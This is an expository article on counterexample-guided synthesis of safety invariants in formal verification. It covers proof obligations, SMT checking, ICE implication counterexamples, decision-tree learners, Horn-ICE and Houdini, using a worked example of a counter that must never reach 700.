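# Counterexample-guided synthesis of safety invariants with a sound checker

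## What is a safety invariant, and what makes it a proof?

A safety invariant is a condition on the state of a system that is true when the system starts, stays true through every step the system can take, and is false in every state the system must avoid. Such a condition is a proof that the system never enters those states, however long it runs. Engineers use safety invariants to verify programs, computer chips and network protocols, and they use a related kind of condition for physical systems, whose states change continuously. Finding an invariant is often the hardest part of the work. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, an untrusted component called the proposer guesses conditions, and a second component called the checker either proves each guess or returns a concrete case where it fails.

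Alan Turing gave a talk in Cambridge in June 1949 on how to check a long program. He proposed that the programmer make assertions about the states the machine can reach, and that a separate checker verify them one at a time. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reprints the text. Turing's analogy was a sum of five four-digit numbers. Given only the total, 26104, the checker has to redo the whole addition at one sitting because of the carries. If the programmer also writes down the total of each column, the checker can do several small additions in any order. Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 developed the idea into a general logic of programs.

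### States, steps and bad states

A state is a complete description of a system at one moment. For a program, that means the value of every variable and the current point in execution. The initial states are those in which the system may start. The step relation is the set of pairs (s, t) such that the system can go from s to t in one step. A state may have several successors, which lets the relation model user input or messages that arrive in an unpredictable order. The bad states are the ones to avoid. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2020) defines a transition system as the combination of initial states, step relation and bad states.

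A state is reachable if it is initial or if some finite chain of steps leads to it from an initial state. A safety property is the claim that no reachable state is in a given set of bad states. It does not guarantee that the system ever finishes or does anything useful. Turing wanted a separate argument for termination, based on a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops.

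A very small system will serve as the running example. A counter x holds an integer. It starts at 3, each step adds 7, and it must never equal 700. In symbols, with x′ for the value after a step:

- Init(x): x = 3
- Step(x, x′): x′ = x + 7
- Bad(x): x = 700

The counter goes through 3, 10, 17 and so on, reaches 696 after 99 steps, and then goes to 703. Because it only increases, a hundred steps of simulation are enough to check the safety property. Simulation is rarely enough for real systems. A program with inputs has a vast number of possible runs, often of unlimited length, and a test covers only the runs that somebody tried.

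### Three proof obligations

Let I be a candidate condition. It has to meet three proof obligations, each for all states s and t:

1. Every initial state satisfies I: Init(s) ⇒ I(s).
2. Every step preserves I: I(s) ∧ Step(s, t) ⇒ I(t).
3. I excludes every bad state: I(s) ⇒ ¬Bad(s).

A condition that meets the first two is an inductive invariant. If it also meets the third, it proves safety.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Take any reachable state and a chain s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that leads to it from an initial state s₀. The first obligation ensures that s₀ satisfies I. The second ensures that if sₖ satisfies I, so does sₖ₊₁. Hence sₙ satisfies I, and the third obligation ensures that it is not bad. Since the choice of state was arbitrary, no reachable state is bad. The obligations involve only single states and single steps, but the conclusion covers runs of every length. The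 argument does not depend on whether the invariant I came from a theorem, a guess or a random generator.

Every safe system has such a condition in principle, because its set of reachable states contains the initial states, is closed under steps and contains no bad states. Feldman and colleagues state that a system with finitely many Boolean variables is safe if and only if it has an inductive invariant that excludes the bad states. When a system has infinitely many states, the set of reachable states still exists, but there may be no formula for it in the language that the checker accepts.

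Programmers usually meet the same three conditions as a rule about loops, which goes back to Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. The now common notation {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For the loop "while B do S", Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, give the rule with three premises:

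- P ⇒ I (establishment)
- {I ∧ B} S {I} (preservation)
- I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q (post-condition)

The triple {P} while B do S {Q} follows from these. The initial states are those that satisfy P, a step is one pass through the loop body, and a bad state is one in which the loop has stopped and Q is false. We can write the counter in this form as {x = 3} while x ≠ 700 do x := x + 7 {false}. No state satisfies "false", so this triple can be true only if the loop never stops, which means that x never becomes 700. This works because, as Hoare stressed, the notation describes a program's results only if the program terminates.

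### A true condition that is not a proof

The counter's safety property, "x is not 700", is an invariant in the plain sense, because it is true in every reachable state, but it is not inductive. As a candidate, it meets the first obligation, since 3 is not 700, and the third trivially. It fails the second because 693 satisfies it and one step from 693 leads to 700. The counter never reaches 693, which is a multiple of 7, but the second obligation covers every state that satisfies the candidate, reachable or not.

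Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CIll* that, in general, if a condition holds in all reachable states but is not inductive, then any state that satisfies it but can step to a violation must be unreachable. Otherwise the system could reach the violation too. One can therefore safely exclude such a state. For the counter, this process never finishes. After excluding 693, one has to exclude 686, then 679, and so on without end, since the integers have no smallest member. Assuming more history doesn't help either. In k-induction, which Su and colleagues also describe, the preservation step may assume that the last k states were all good instead of only the last one. But for any k, the chain 700 − 7k, …, 686, 693 consists of k good states and the next state is 700, so the preservation step still fails.

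The condition that works captures why the counter misses 700: x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7.

1. The initial state is 3 = 7·0 + 3, which leaves remainder 3.
2. If x = 7q + 3 for some integer q, then x + 7 = 7(q + 1) + 3, which also leaves remainder 3.
3. 700 = 7·100 leaves remainder 0, so the condition excludes it.

This completes the proof. The condition includes some states the counter never reaches, such as −4. This is harmless because from −4 the counter would only go to 3 and continue as usual. A different condition, "x is not a multiple of 7", also meets all three obligations.

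The same gap occurs in ordinary code. Li and colleagues take a C program with a variable a that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 in each of m passes through a loop. The program asserts at the end that a lies between −m and m. That statement is true throughout the run, but it is not inductive, because with m = 5 it allows a = 5 at the start of the first pass, which could then raise a to 6. A working invariant is that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, where j is the loop counter, and that j lies between 1 and m + 1. Without the upper limit on j, the candidate fails for a different reason. It still holds at the start and every pass preserves it, but it allows the loop to end with j far above m, and then a may be out of range.

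In larger proofs, preservation takes most of the work. *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence* (2024) describes a proof about a protocol that keeps copies of shared memory consistent between devices. The first and third obligations were relatively easy. The second, preservation, required a separate proof for each combination of the invariant's n parts and the protocol's m transition rules, or n × m proofs in all. Whenever one of these could not be completed, another part had to be added to the invariant, and that part needed its own proof for every rule. A part that turned out to exclude legitimate states caused even more trouble, because somebody had to change or delete it.

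This also determines what a counterexample to a candidate must look like. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for exchanging software-verification tasks, lets a counterexample "leap" into any state that satisfies the invariant, even one that no execution reaches. Without the leap, the format could not record 693 as the reason "x is not 700" fails.

### What an SMT solver does with a candidate

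The checker for such obligations usually uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data types can be satisfied. An obligation is a claim about all values, but the solver searches for particular values that satisfy a formula, so the checker negates the obligation first. To test whether p implies q, it searches for values that make p true and q false. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) describes this method for checking an implication. The counter requires three such queries per candidate.

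| Obligation | Query | I: "x ≠ 700" | I: "x mod 7 = 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states satisfy I | x = 3 ∧ ¬I(x) | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable |
| Steps preserve I | I(x) ∧ x′ = x + 7 ∧ ¬I(x′) | satisfiable: x = 693, x′ = 700 | unsatisfiable |
| I excludes bad states | I(x) ∧ x = 700 | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable |

"Unsatisfiable" means that no values break the obligation, so it holds for all integers. "Satisfiable" comes with an assignment that breaks the obligation, called the counterexample. *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the counterexample's form depends on which obligation failed. If the first fails, the counterexample is a single state that the next candidate must include; if the third fails, it is a single state that the next candidate must exclude. If preservation fails, it is a pair of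 states, which alone does not determine whether to drop the earlier state or add the later one. Any of these counterexamples refutes the candidate, but usually does not show that the system is unsafe; the pair 693 and 700, for example, is no evidence that the counter is unsafe.

The third possible answer is "unknown". A solver may run out of time or memory, or its methods may not cover the formula. Barrett and colleagues define this answer as an inconclusive search, so it doesn't prove the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Some solvers still print values after an "unknown", but the standard requires those values to satisfy the formulas only when the answer is "satisfiable", so a checker should test them before reporting them as counterexamples.

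The answers also depend on what the symbols mean. *Ints* (Tinelli, 2010), the standard's definition of integer arithmetic, makes the integers unbounded and puts every remainder on division by 7 between 0 and 6, even for negative numbers, so −4 leaves remainder 3, whereas in C −4 % 7 is −4. A counter in a fixed-width register wraps round when it overflows, so it has a different step relation and needs its own proof.

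### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since rejecting every claim is sound and accepting every claim is complete. Here, the claim is that a particular condition meets the three obligations for a particular system. The condition "x is not 700" does not meet them, even though the counter is safe, so a checker that is both sound and complete would reject it.

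Unsoundness is a more serious fault than incompleteness. If a checker sometimes gives up on a good candidate, somebody has to find another or go without a proof. But if it sometimes accepts a false claim, none of its acceptances can be trusted on the verdict alone. The induction proof above needs only soundness. Some incompleteness is also unavoidable, because no algorithm decides every formula that involves multiplication of integers. A sound solver for such formulas must therefore sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever. The counter's queries use only addition and division by a fixed number, and complete procedures exist for those.

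### Why checking is usually easier than finding

Checking a candidate means determining whether all states and steps satisfy the obligations. Finding one means determining whether any condition exists for which they do, out of an enormous number of possible formulas. Feldman and colleagues show that, for systems with n Boolean variables, deciding whether there is an invariant of modest length (at most polynomial in n, written as a conjunction of clauses) is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. The problem therefore remains hard even for an algorithm that can call a perfect solver for Boolean formulas and get each answer instantly. With the same solver, checking a given candidate takes three calls.

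Their example is similar to the counter. An n-bit number starts at zero, grows by an even amount at each step, and must never have all its bits equal to 1. It never does, because it stays even. A fixed setting determines which of the n bits counts as the last, but one short clause per setting is enough to state that the last bit is 0. A search that starts from the safety property and excludes one dangerous state at a time has to exclude exponentially many states before it finds the same invariant.

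The difficulty of the search also depends on the language used to express invariants. Su and colleagues describe a small circuit that adds the same three inputs in two different orders and must always get equal results. The safety property is not inductive, but it becomes inductive when combined with the equation r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 between four intermediate registers, which a person who understands the circuit can write down at once. IC3, a leading algorithm for hardware verification, builds invariants from clauses over single bits. Without auxiliary variables, it would need exponentially many clauses in the width of the registers.

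Checking an invariant is not always much easier than finding one. Even for Boolean formulas, the known methods for showing that a query is unsatisfiable can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding an invariant also becomes easier if the candidates are restricted enough. When the invariant must be a conjunction of conditions from a fixed list, an algorithm called Houdini starts with the whole list, removes the conditions that fail, and needs only a polynomial number of solver calls. However, the list may not contain the conditions the proof requires. In the counter example, Houdini could have helped only if someone had already thought to include a condition about remainders.

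## How do the proposer and the checker work together?

The loop comes from program synthesis, which tries to construct programs automatically from a description of what they should do. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau et al., 2006) introduced a language in which a programmer writes a program with holes, called a sketch, and a separate specification. A synthesizer then fills the holes so that the program meets the specification. For example, to double x quickly, a programmer could write "shift the bits of x left by ?? places" with x + x as the specification, and the synthesizer would have to find that the missing number is 1. It can use any method to find that number, because the compiler guarantees that the finished program is correct.

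The same group's draft from January 2006, *Sketching with Partial Programs*, splits the work between two SAT solvers, programs that search for values making a Boolean formula true. One solver fills the holes. The other looks for an input on which the completed program fails, and every such input becomes a new constraint for the first solver. Two years later, *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík) used the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, for a version that handles concurrent programs. In *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), inductive synthesis means generating candidates from concrete examples. This is unrelated to the induction over steps that makes an inductive invariant a proof.

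To search for invariants with the same loop, one replaces the holes with an unknown condition I, and the specification with the three proof obligations:

```
sample := empty
repeat:
    I := propose(sample)
    if there is no I:                stop without a result
    answer := check(I)
    if answer is "proved":           return I
    if answer is a counterexample:   add it to sample
    if answer is "unknown":          stop, or ask for a different I
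```

Much of the research literature calls the proposer the learner and the checker the teacher or verifier.

### From all states to a few

Written as one formula, the task is to find a condition that works for all states:

∃ I ∀ s, t: (Init(s) ⇒ I(s)) ∧ (I(s) ∧ Step(s, t) ⇒ I(t)) ∧ (I(s) ⇒ ¬Bad(s))

The problem is hard because the "there is" is followed by a "for all", so a solver searching for I would have to consider every pair of states for each I it tries. The loop avoids this by splitting the two quantifiers between the components. The checker receives a fixed I and searches for a single pair (s, t) that makes the bracketed part false. The proposer receives a finite list of pairs (s₁, t₁), …, (sₖ, tₖ), called the sample, and searches for an I that makes the bracketed part true for every pair in the sample, without considering other pairs.

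The proposer only has to find a condition that fits a finite sample of states. Every safety invariant fits every such sample, but a condition that fits the sample may fail on other states, so the checker has to verify it for all states. If no condition the proposer can express fits the sample, then none of them is an invariant, and there is no point in searching further among them.

*Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) gives a small example. The task is to find a function g such that g(x) + 1 > 0 for every real number x. The proposer starts with g(x) = x. The checker finds the counterexample x = −1, where g(x) + 1 is 0. Every later candidate must then satisfy g(−1) + 1 > 0. The proposer tries g(x) = x², for which g(−1) + 1 is 2, and the checker finds no counterexample among the real numbers. One counterexample was enough here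 only because the second guess happened to be right.

### Why the result is an invariant

Suppose the checker is sound and the loop returns a condition I. The loop returns a condition only when the checker has just output "proved" for it. A sound checker never accepts a false claim, so I meets all three proof obligations. By induction on the number of steps, no reachable state is bad.

This proof doesn't depend on the proposer or the sample, so the sample may even contain errors. A wrong counterexample can steer the proposer away from good candidates, so that the loop runs longer or finds nothing, but it can't make the loop return a false invariant.

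Ahmed and colleagues tried two proposers when they searched for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a physical system that starts near an equilibrium stays near it. One was the SMT solver Z3, which calculates exactly. The other was Gurobi, an optimisation program that calculates with rounded numbers and so may propose a slightly wrong function. Z3 checked the candidates from both, so rounding errors in Gurobi could invalidate a candidate but not the final result.

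The proof requires the loop to return exactly the formula that the checker examined. If a tool checks a formula with the coefficient 0.3333333 and then prints 0.33, it prints a different, unchecked formula. The guarantee also applies only if the loop returns something. If the proposer always answers "x is even", the loop never produces a false proof for the counter, but it also never proves the counter safe.

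### A run on the counter

The counter starts at 3, adds 7 at each step and must never equal 700. One possible proposer guesses freely among the candidate invariants that fit its sample.

| Round | Candidate | Why the checker rejects it | Constraint added to the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is even | 3 is an initial state and is odd | contain 3 |
| 2 | x > 0 | contains the bad state 700 | exclude 700 |
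| 3 | 0 < x < 700 | contains 695 but not 702 | exclude 695 or contain 702 |
| 4 | 0 < x < 690 | contains 685 but not 692 | exclude 685 or contain 692 |
| 5 | x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 | accepted | none |

"x is even" fails all three obligations because it excludes 3, contains 700 and allows a step out of it from 2 to 9, but the checker needs to report only one failure. The state 3 is a positive example, which later candidates must contain, and 700 is a negative example, which they must exclude. The candidate in round 3 fits both examples but fails at its upper edge, where seven steps, starting from 693 through 699, lead out of it. The checker returns one of these, the step from 695 to 702, as an implication counterexample. The proposer then lowers the upper limit to 690, which excludes 695, but the new candidate fails in the same way on the step from 685 to 692. The last candidate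 fits the whole sample because it contains neither 695 nor 685, which leave remainders 2 and 6 when divided by 7.

Nothing in the sample suggests remainders. The condition "0 < x < 680" would have fitted the four constraints equally well, and a proposer limited to intervals would have had to keep proposing conditions of this kind and could never succeed. An interval here is a set of integers that contains every integer between any two of its members, and it may be unbounded in either or both directions. An interval that is an inductive invariant of the counter contains 3 and, by preservation, 10, 17 and so on up to 703. It therefore also contains the bad state 700, which lies between 3 and 703.

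Joining several intervals with "or" makes a solution possible, but it takes at least 101 intervals. Every valid invariant contains the reachable states 3, 10, …, 703 and excludes 7, 14, …, 700, since each of the excluded states leads to 700. The two lists alternate, so each reachable state in the list needs its own interval. A union of 101 intervals is enough, with one for each of 3, 10, …, 696 and one for everything from 703 upwards. If the language includes remainders, one short equation is enough.

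So the proposer's language must contain an invariant, preferably a short one. Sometimes the sample is enough to show that it doesn't. For the counter, each implication rules out at most seven of the 697 intervals from 3 to an upper limit below 700, so an interval-only proposer would need at least a hundred implications before it could report that no interval fits. Course notes from the University of Washington (2026) treat this outcome as a normal way for the loop to end. It means the sketch can't express a correct program, and the usual response is to allow more forms and start again.

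### Why the checker cannot label 695

Ordinary machine-learning algorithms for classification learn from labeled points. The states 3 and 700 have labels, but the checker can't label 695. Garg, Löding and colleagues showed why in *ICE* (2014).

The next candidate may drop 695 or add 702, and the counter has valid invariants of both kinds. "x leaves remainder 3" excludes both states, while "x is not a multiple of 7" includes both. If the checker labels 695 as negative, it rules out the valid invariant "x is not a multiple of 7", and if it labels 702 as positive, it rules out "x leaves remainder 3". Looking further along the run doesn't settle which label is right, because the counter never reaches 695 or 702, and neither state leads to 700. Several earlier methods had the checker pick one label arbitrarily, in the hope that some invariant would remain. According to Garg and colleagues, this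 can keep the search from ever ending, prevent the proposer from finding the simplest invariant, and introduce a bias that is hard to control.

Their solution is to give the proposer the pair unchanged. ICE stands for examples, counter-examples and implications, and the pair (695, 702) is an implication. It requires only that if the next candidate contains 695, it also contains 702, which is true of both valid invariants above. The proposer decides how to meet this constraint, for instance by choosing whichever option gives the simpler formula. Substituting s = 695 and t = 702 into the preservation obligation gives the same constraint, I(695) ⇒ I(702).

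Garg and colleagues require a checker to make progress, meaning that every counterexample it returns rules out the current candidate, and to be honest, meaning that no counterexample rules out a valid invariant. A checker that only labels states as inside or outside the invariant can't always do both. For example, the candidate "x leaves remainder 3, or x = 695" contains every state that all valid invariants share and excludes every state that they all exclude, so no honest label contradicts it. The candidate still fails because it contains 695 but not 702, the next state. The checker can only express this failure as an implication that any invariant containing 695 must also contain 702.

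Some implications reduce to labels. Had the checker returned the step from 693 to 700 in round 3, the known negative example 700 would have forced the next candidate to exclude 693. Similarly, a step from a positive example makes its end point positive. If a chain of these implications runs from an initial state to a bad state, no set of states can fit the sample, and the chain is a real run of the system that violates the safety property. Otherwise, the set containing the positive examples and every state that the sampled implications add to them fits the sample. A correct sample is therefore contradictory only when the system is unsafe, although the candidate language may be unable to express a set that fits a consistent sample.

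Honesty and soundness are different properties, since a dishonest counterexample can make the search miss an invariant, while an unsound acceptance produces a false proof. Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015), in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, extend the requirements of progress and honesty to synthesis in general. They point out that the teacher in textbook learning has the right labels for a single target, whereas synthesis may have many acceptable targets and the checker has only a test that each must pass. They also argue that "counterexample-guided" is too vague a description of a method unless the form of the sample is specified. In a competition for synthesis tools, solvers that used ICE samples outperformed general-purpose synthesis solvers on invariant problems, although both ran the same kind of loop.

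In an example from the ICE paper, the proposer works only with states, so it doesn't need to reason about arrays or C, which the checker handles. A C function receives an array a and a position p between 25 and 74 with a[p] = 1. It loops over positions i = 0 to 99, sets j to 1 whenever a[i] = 1, and asserts at the end that j = 1. One invariant that works is "if i > p, then j = 1". Given a few values of i, j and p from the start of the loop and a few forbidden ones near its end, a proposer may well guess "if i > 50, then j = 1". This guess fits all the examples but isn't inductive, because the state i = 50, j = 0, p = 25 can lead to i = 51, j = 0, p = 25. The checker returns that pair of states.

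The proposer in the ICE paper is itself a solver. It fixes a template, a formula whose constants and variables have not yet been chosen, made of inequalities such as x − y ≤ c joined by "and" and "or". For each state p in the sample, it introduces a true-or-false variable b(p), which records whether the candidate contains p. A positive example requires b(p) to be true, a negative example requires it to be false, and an implication from p to q becomes b(p) ⇒ b(q). Further constraints link each b(p) to the template. The solver then chooses the constants and classifies the undecided states at the same time. If no choice satisfies the constraints, the proposer tries a larger template. The proposer found an adequate invariant for every program in the comparison, in under 15 seconds each, while each of the four other tools failed on some programs.

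### Learning a decision tree from implications

Solving such a constraint system from scratch gets slow as the sample grows. In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples* (2016), Garg, Neider and colleagues replaced the solver with decision-tree learning, a standard machine-learning method that they adapted to handle implications. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a state, such as whether x is at most 685, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf marked positive or negative. The tree represents a formula that is the "or" of all paths ending in a positive leaf, where each path is the "and" of its test results.

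The classical algorithm builds the tree from the top. It picks a question that separates positive from negative examples well, divides the sample by the answers, and continues in each half until every leaf contains examples of one kind. It never goes back on a choice, which makes it fast. Implications complicate matters because their end points have no label at first. The adapted algorithm leaves them open and decides late:

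1. When a node contains no negative states, it becomes a positive leaf, and all the open states in it become positive.
2. When a node contains no positive states, it becomes a negative leaf, and all the open states in it become negative.
3. After each such decision the algorithm carries the labels along the implications. For a pair (s, t), a positive s makes t positive, and a negative t makes s negative.

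After the first four rounds of the counter, the sample contains the positive state 3, the negative state 700, and implications from 695 to 702 and from 685 to 692. Suppose the tree first tests whether x ≤ 685. The states 3 and 685 pass, and neither is negative, so they form a positive leaf and 685 becomes positive. The implication then makes 692 positive too, although it lies on the other side of the tree. That side now contains a positive state and a negative one, so the algorithm adds another test, say x ≤ 692. The states 695, 700 and 702 end up in a negative leaf. The resulting candidate, "x ≤ 692", fits the sample but fails the next check.

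If the questions may also use the remainder r of x on division by 7, the tree can start with "is r at most 2?" instead. The answer is yes for the states 700, 695 and 702, which form a negative leaf, and no for 3, 685 and 692, which form a positive one. The candidate is "r is greater than 2". The checker accepts it because steps don't change the remainder, 3 has remainder 3, and 700 has remainder 0. This invariant differs from the one in the table but proves the same safety property.

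The tree always fits the sample, whatever questions the algorithm picks. Labels are always propagated as far as the implications allow, so an open state that led to a negative state would already be negative, and an open state reached from a positive state would already be positive. So the algorithm can give the open states in a leaf either label without breaking an implication. Since any two different states differ in the value of some variable, further questions can always separate a mixed group.

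Picking good questions still matters, because it determines how small the tree is and how well it generalises. The classical measure is entropy. For a group in which a fraction q is positive, it equals −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is 0 for a pure group and 1 for an even mixture. With open states q is not known. Garg and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the start of an implication is positive with probability q. The end is then positive with probability q + (1 − q)q, since it must be positive if the start is, and is otherwise free. For p positive states, n negative states and i implications, this leads to the equation

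i·q² + (p + n − i)·q − p = 0.

For the counter's sample, with p = n = 1 and i = 2, the solution is q = 1/√2, or about 0.71. This value is above one half because implications can force states to be positive but can never by themselves prevent states from being positive.

A second measure is based on the observation that successful proposers had almost always learned to give both ends of an implication the same label. It keeps the classical calculation for labelled states but subtracts a penalty for every implication whose ends a question separates. No penalty applies when the start looks negative and the end looks positive, because that separation does no harm.

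The decision-tree learner found an invariant for every program in a test set of more than 50, within 60 seconds each, whether it used the entropy measure or the penalty. The solver-based ICE proposer timed out on five programs. On the rest it took 244 seconds in total, compared with 57 for the entropy measure and 49 for the penalty. When the learner ignored implications in choosing its questions, its trees were about 20% larger, and on some simple programs the search never ended. Garg and colleagues were surprised that a heuristic method converged on all the programs, and they credit the checker's guidance.

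### Several unknown conditions at once

Most real programs need more than one invariant. A program with functions needs a contract for each function, and a program with several threads needs a condition for each point in each thread. D'Souza and colleagues found that simple implications are not enough for such programs.

Suppose a program runs a piece of code and then calls a function. The condition A before the code, the contract B of the function and the condition C after the call are all unknown. C must hold at the end whenever A holds at the start and the function's result satisfies B. A counterexample consists of a starting state a that satisfies A, a result b that satisfies B and a final state c that violates C. The proposer can repair the failure by changing A to exclude a, B to exclude b or C to include c. This gives the constraint A(a) ∧ B(b) ⇒ C(c). An implication of this form,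 with two premises, is a Horn clause, hence the name Horn-ICE.

D'Souza and colleagues illustrate the process with two threads that share the variables x and y, both 0 at the start. One thread adds 1 to x after testing that x < y, the other adds 3 to y, and the claim is that x ≤ y when both have finished. The proof requires twelve conditions, ten for points in the threads and two for how each thread may change the shared variables. The proposer begins with "true" for all of them. The checker returns the state x = 2, y = 1, which the final conditions of both threads allow. At least one of those conditions must exclude it, but the checker can't tell which. Many rounds later, the proposer arrives at x ≤ y for nearly every point and x < y just before the addition to x. Its other two conditions are that the first thread doesn't change y and keeps x ≤ y, and that the second thread doesn't change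 x and never lowers y.

When an implication has several premises, a decision-tree learner can no longer simply propagate labels along it. If s₁ ∧ s₂ ⇒ t is a constraint and t becomes negative, then s₁ or s₂ must also become negative, but it isn't yet clear which. Choosing at once might lead to a contradiction later. Before the Horn-ICE algorithm turns a node into a leaf, it runs a small logic solver to determine whether the new labels are compatible with all the constraints and which other states they force to be positive or negative. If a positive leaf is impossible, the algorithm tries a negative one, and if that also fails, it splits the node with another question. For n states and h constraints, this takes time proportional to at most h·n³. The algorithm is still guaranteed to find a fitting tree whenever the constraints are consistent and the available questions can distinguish the states.

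The algorithm grows the trees for all the conditions side by side. If it finished one condition before starting the next, it might settle on "true" for the first and so force another to become very complicated.

The tool verified all 56 programs in a set of sequential benchmarks. SeaHorn, an established verifier, verified 43, but the comparison is loose because the two tools generate different obligations and search for different kinds of formula. The tool also verified all 24 concurrent and recursive programs it was tested on. The slowest of these was Peterson's algorithm, which prevents two processes from using a resource at the same time and took 65 seconds to verify. In these tests, the checker returned an implication only when it could find no positive or negative example, yet it still returned 277 implications for Peterson's algorithm.

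### When the checker has no real counterexample

Everything so far assumes that a failed check produces actual program states, but some checkers can't guarantee this. For programs that manipulate linked lists and trees, or whose conditions quantify over all positions in an array, the obligations are often in a logic that no algorithm can decide. Checkers for such programs translate the obligation into a simpler, decidable logic. The translation is sound, meaning that if the simpler formula is valid, so is the original. If the simpler formula is not valid, the solver produces values that violate it, but these may not describe any real state of the program, so the failure shows only that this checker couldn't find a proof.

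Neider, Garg and colleagues (2017), in *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines*, found a way to learn from such failures. They fix a list of basic conditions, called predicates, and let the proposer combine them with "and" and "or". When a check fails, the solver's values determine which predicates are true before the code runs and which are false after it. Call the first group T and the second group F. The checker was unable to get from "everything in T" to "at least one of F". The feedback depends on which obligation failed:

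- If the failure concerns the initial states, the next candidate must not imply "at least one of F", because the checker would fail to prove that as well.
- If it concerns the bad states, the next candidate must not follow from "everything in T", because it would be too weak in the same way.
- If it concerns preservation, the next candidate must meet at least one of these two demands.

The feedback never rules out an invariant that the checker could prove, provided the checker meets two basic logical conditions. If it fails to prove a conclusion, it must also fail to prove any stronger one. If it fails to prove something from an assumption, it must also fail to prove it from any weaker one. The feedback may rule out true invariants that the checker can't prove, but the loop could not have returned those anyway.

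The three kinds of feedback correspond to positive examples, negative examples and implications. The only difference is that a point in the sample is a pattern of true and false predicates instead of a program state. Existing ICE proposers therefore work without change.

In one of the paper's examples, the checker determines which of two equivalent conditions the proposer ends up suggesting. A program receives an array A in which every number from 0 to N − 1 occurs exactly once, and constructs its inverse B. When it finishes, A[B[x]] = x should hold for every x in range. The list of predicates contains this condition and a second version restricted to those x for which inImage(x) holds. The two are equivalent because inImage returns true for every input, but the checker tries out "for all" statements only at selected terms, and mentioning inImage makes it select the right ones. The proposer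 first suggests both versions together, and the checker fails on the plain one. The feedback excludes that version, so the proposer then suggests only the one with inImage, which the checker accepts.

Neider and colleagues tested the method on 82 routines for lists and trees, with Houdini as the proposer and often with hundreds of predicates. The method found what was missing in all 82, and a conjunction of these predicates was always sufficient. For most groups of routines, the median time was below ten seconds.

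The method needs the solver to produce values. A solver that runs out of time produces none, and Neider and colleagues exclude such solvers from their framework. The loop remains sound in that case, but the proposer can rule out only the formula that the checker failed to prove. It can't rule out the set of states that the formula describes, because another formula for the same set may still succeed, as the version with inImage did.

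## Does the search end, and how many checks does it need?

A sound checker ensures that anything the loop returns is an invariant, but the loop may never return anything. Whether it does depends on the set of candidates, the order in which the proposer tries them and how many candidates each counterexample rules out.

The search always ends if there are only finitely many candidates, the checker always answers, its counterexamples meet the requirements of progress and honesty, and the proposer suggests only candidates that fit its sample. The proposer then never suggests the same candidate twice, so after finitely many rounds it has either found an invariant or run out of candidates.

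With infinitely many candidates, the same proposer can run forever, even when one of the candidates is an invariant. Suppose the candidates for the counter are "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" and every condition that excludes a finite list of numbers. A proposer that starts with "x is not 700" may also exclude 693, then 686, and so on without end. Each candidate it proposes is new and fits the sample, but it never proposes the remainder condition.

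### Making an infinite search end

In the remedy Löding and colleagues describe, the proposer orders the candidates so that each has only finitely many before it, for instance by formula length, and always proposes the earliest one that fits the sample. If the language contains an invariant, the proposer never goes past it, because no valid counterexample rules it out. Since only finitely many candidates come before it and the proposer tries each at most once, the search ends. Any order with this property works, whether or not it puts simpler formulas first. Counterexamples let the proposer skip candidates, but the search would end even if the checker returned only yes or no.

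Löding and colleagues also found a method that does rely on the counterexamples. Suppose the candidates are intervals of integers. The proposer begins with the empty interval, so the checker must either accept it or return a number p that every valid interval contains. After that, the proposer always suggests a largest interval that fits the counterexamples so far. A later suggestion can't contain an earlier one, because the earlier one was already as large as the counterexamples allowed. So compared with any earlier interval, each new one must have at least one end closer to p, which can happen only finitely often. The method extends to boxes in any number of dimensions.

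Both methods assume that the language contains an invariant. If it doesn't, the search may run forever, and there is no general way to find out beforehand. Gurfinkel (2019), in *Machine Learning and Invariant Synthesis*, points out that finding a safe inductive invariant is undecidable even for systems in linear arithmetic, although checking a given one is decidable. For systems with finitely many Boolean variables, both problems are decidable, and the remaining question is how long the search takes.

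### Houdini: n + 1 rounds for 2ⁿ candidates

Houdini, which Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published in 2001, searches the 2ⁿ conjunctions of n listed predicates by deleting those that fail. The counterexample determines which ones go:

- If the checker returns an initial state that the conjunction excludes, Houdini deletes every predicate that is false in that state.
- If the checker returns a step from s to t, Houdini deletes every predicate that is false in t. It could not exclude s instead, because s satisfies all the remaining predicates and so belongs to every conjunction of them.

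Here is a run on the counter with six predicates, which allow 64 conjunctions.

| Round | Conjunction | Counterexample | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is even, x is odd, x < 10, x < 700, x > 0, x mod 7 = 3 | initial state 3 | x is even |
| 2 | x is odd, x < 10, x < 700, x > 0, x mod 7 = 3 | step from 3 to 10 | x is odd, x < 10 |
| 3 | x < 700, x > 0, x mod 7 = 3 | step from 696 to 703 | x < 700 |
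| 4 | x > 0, x mod 7 = 3 | none | none |

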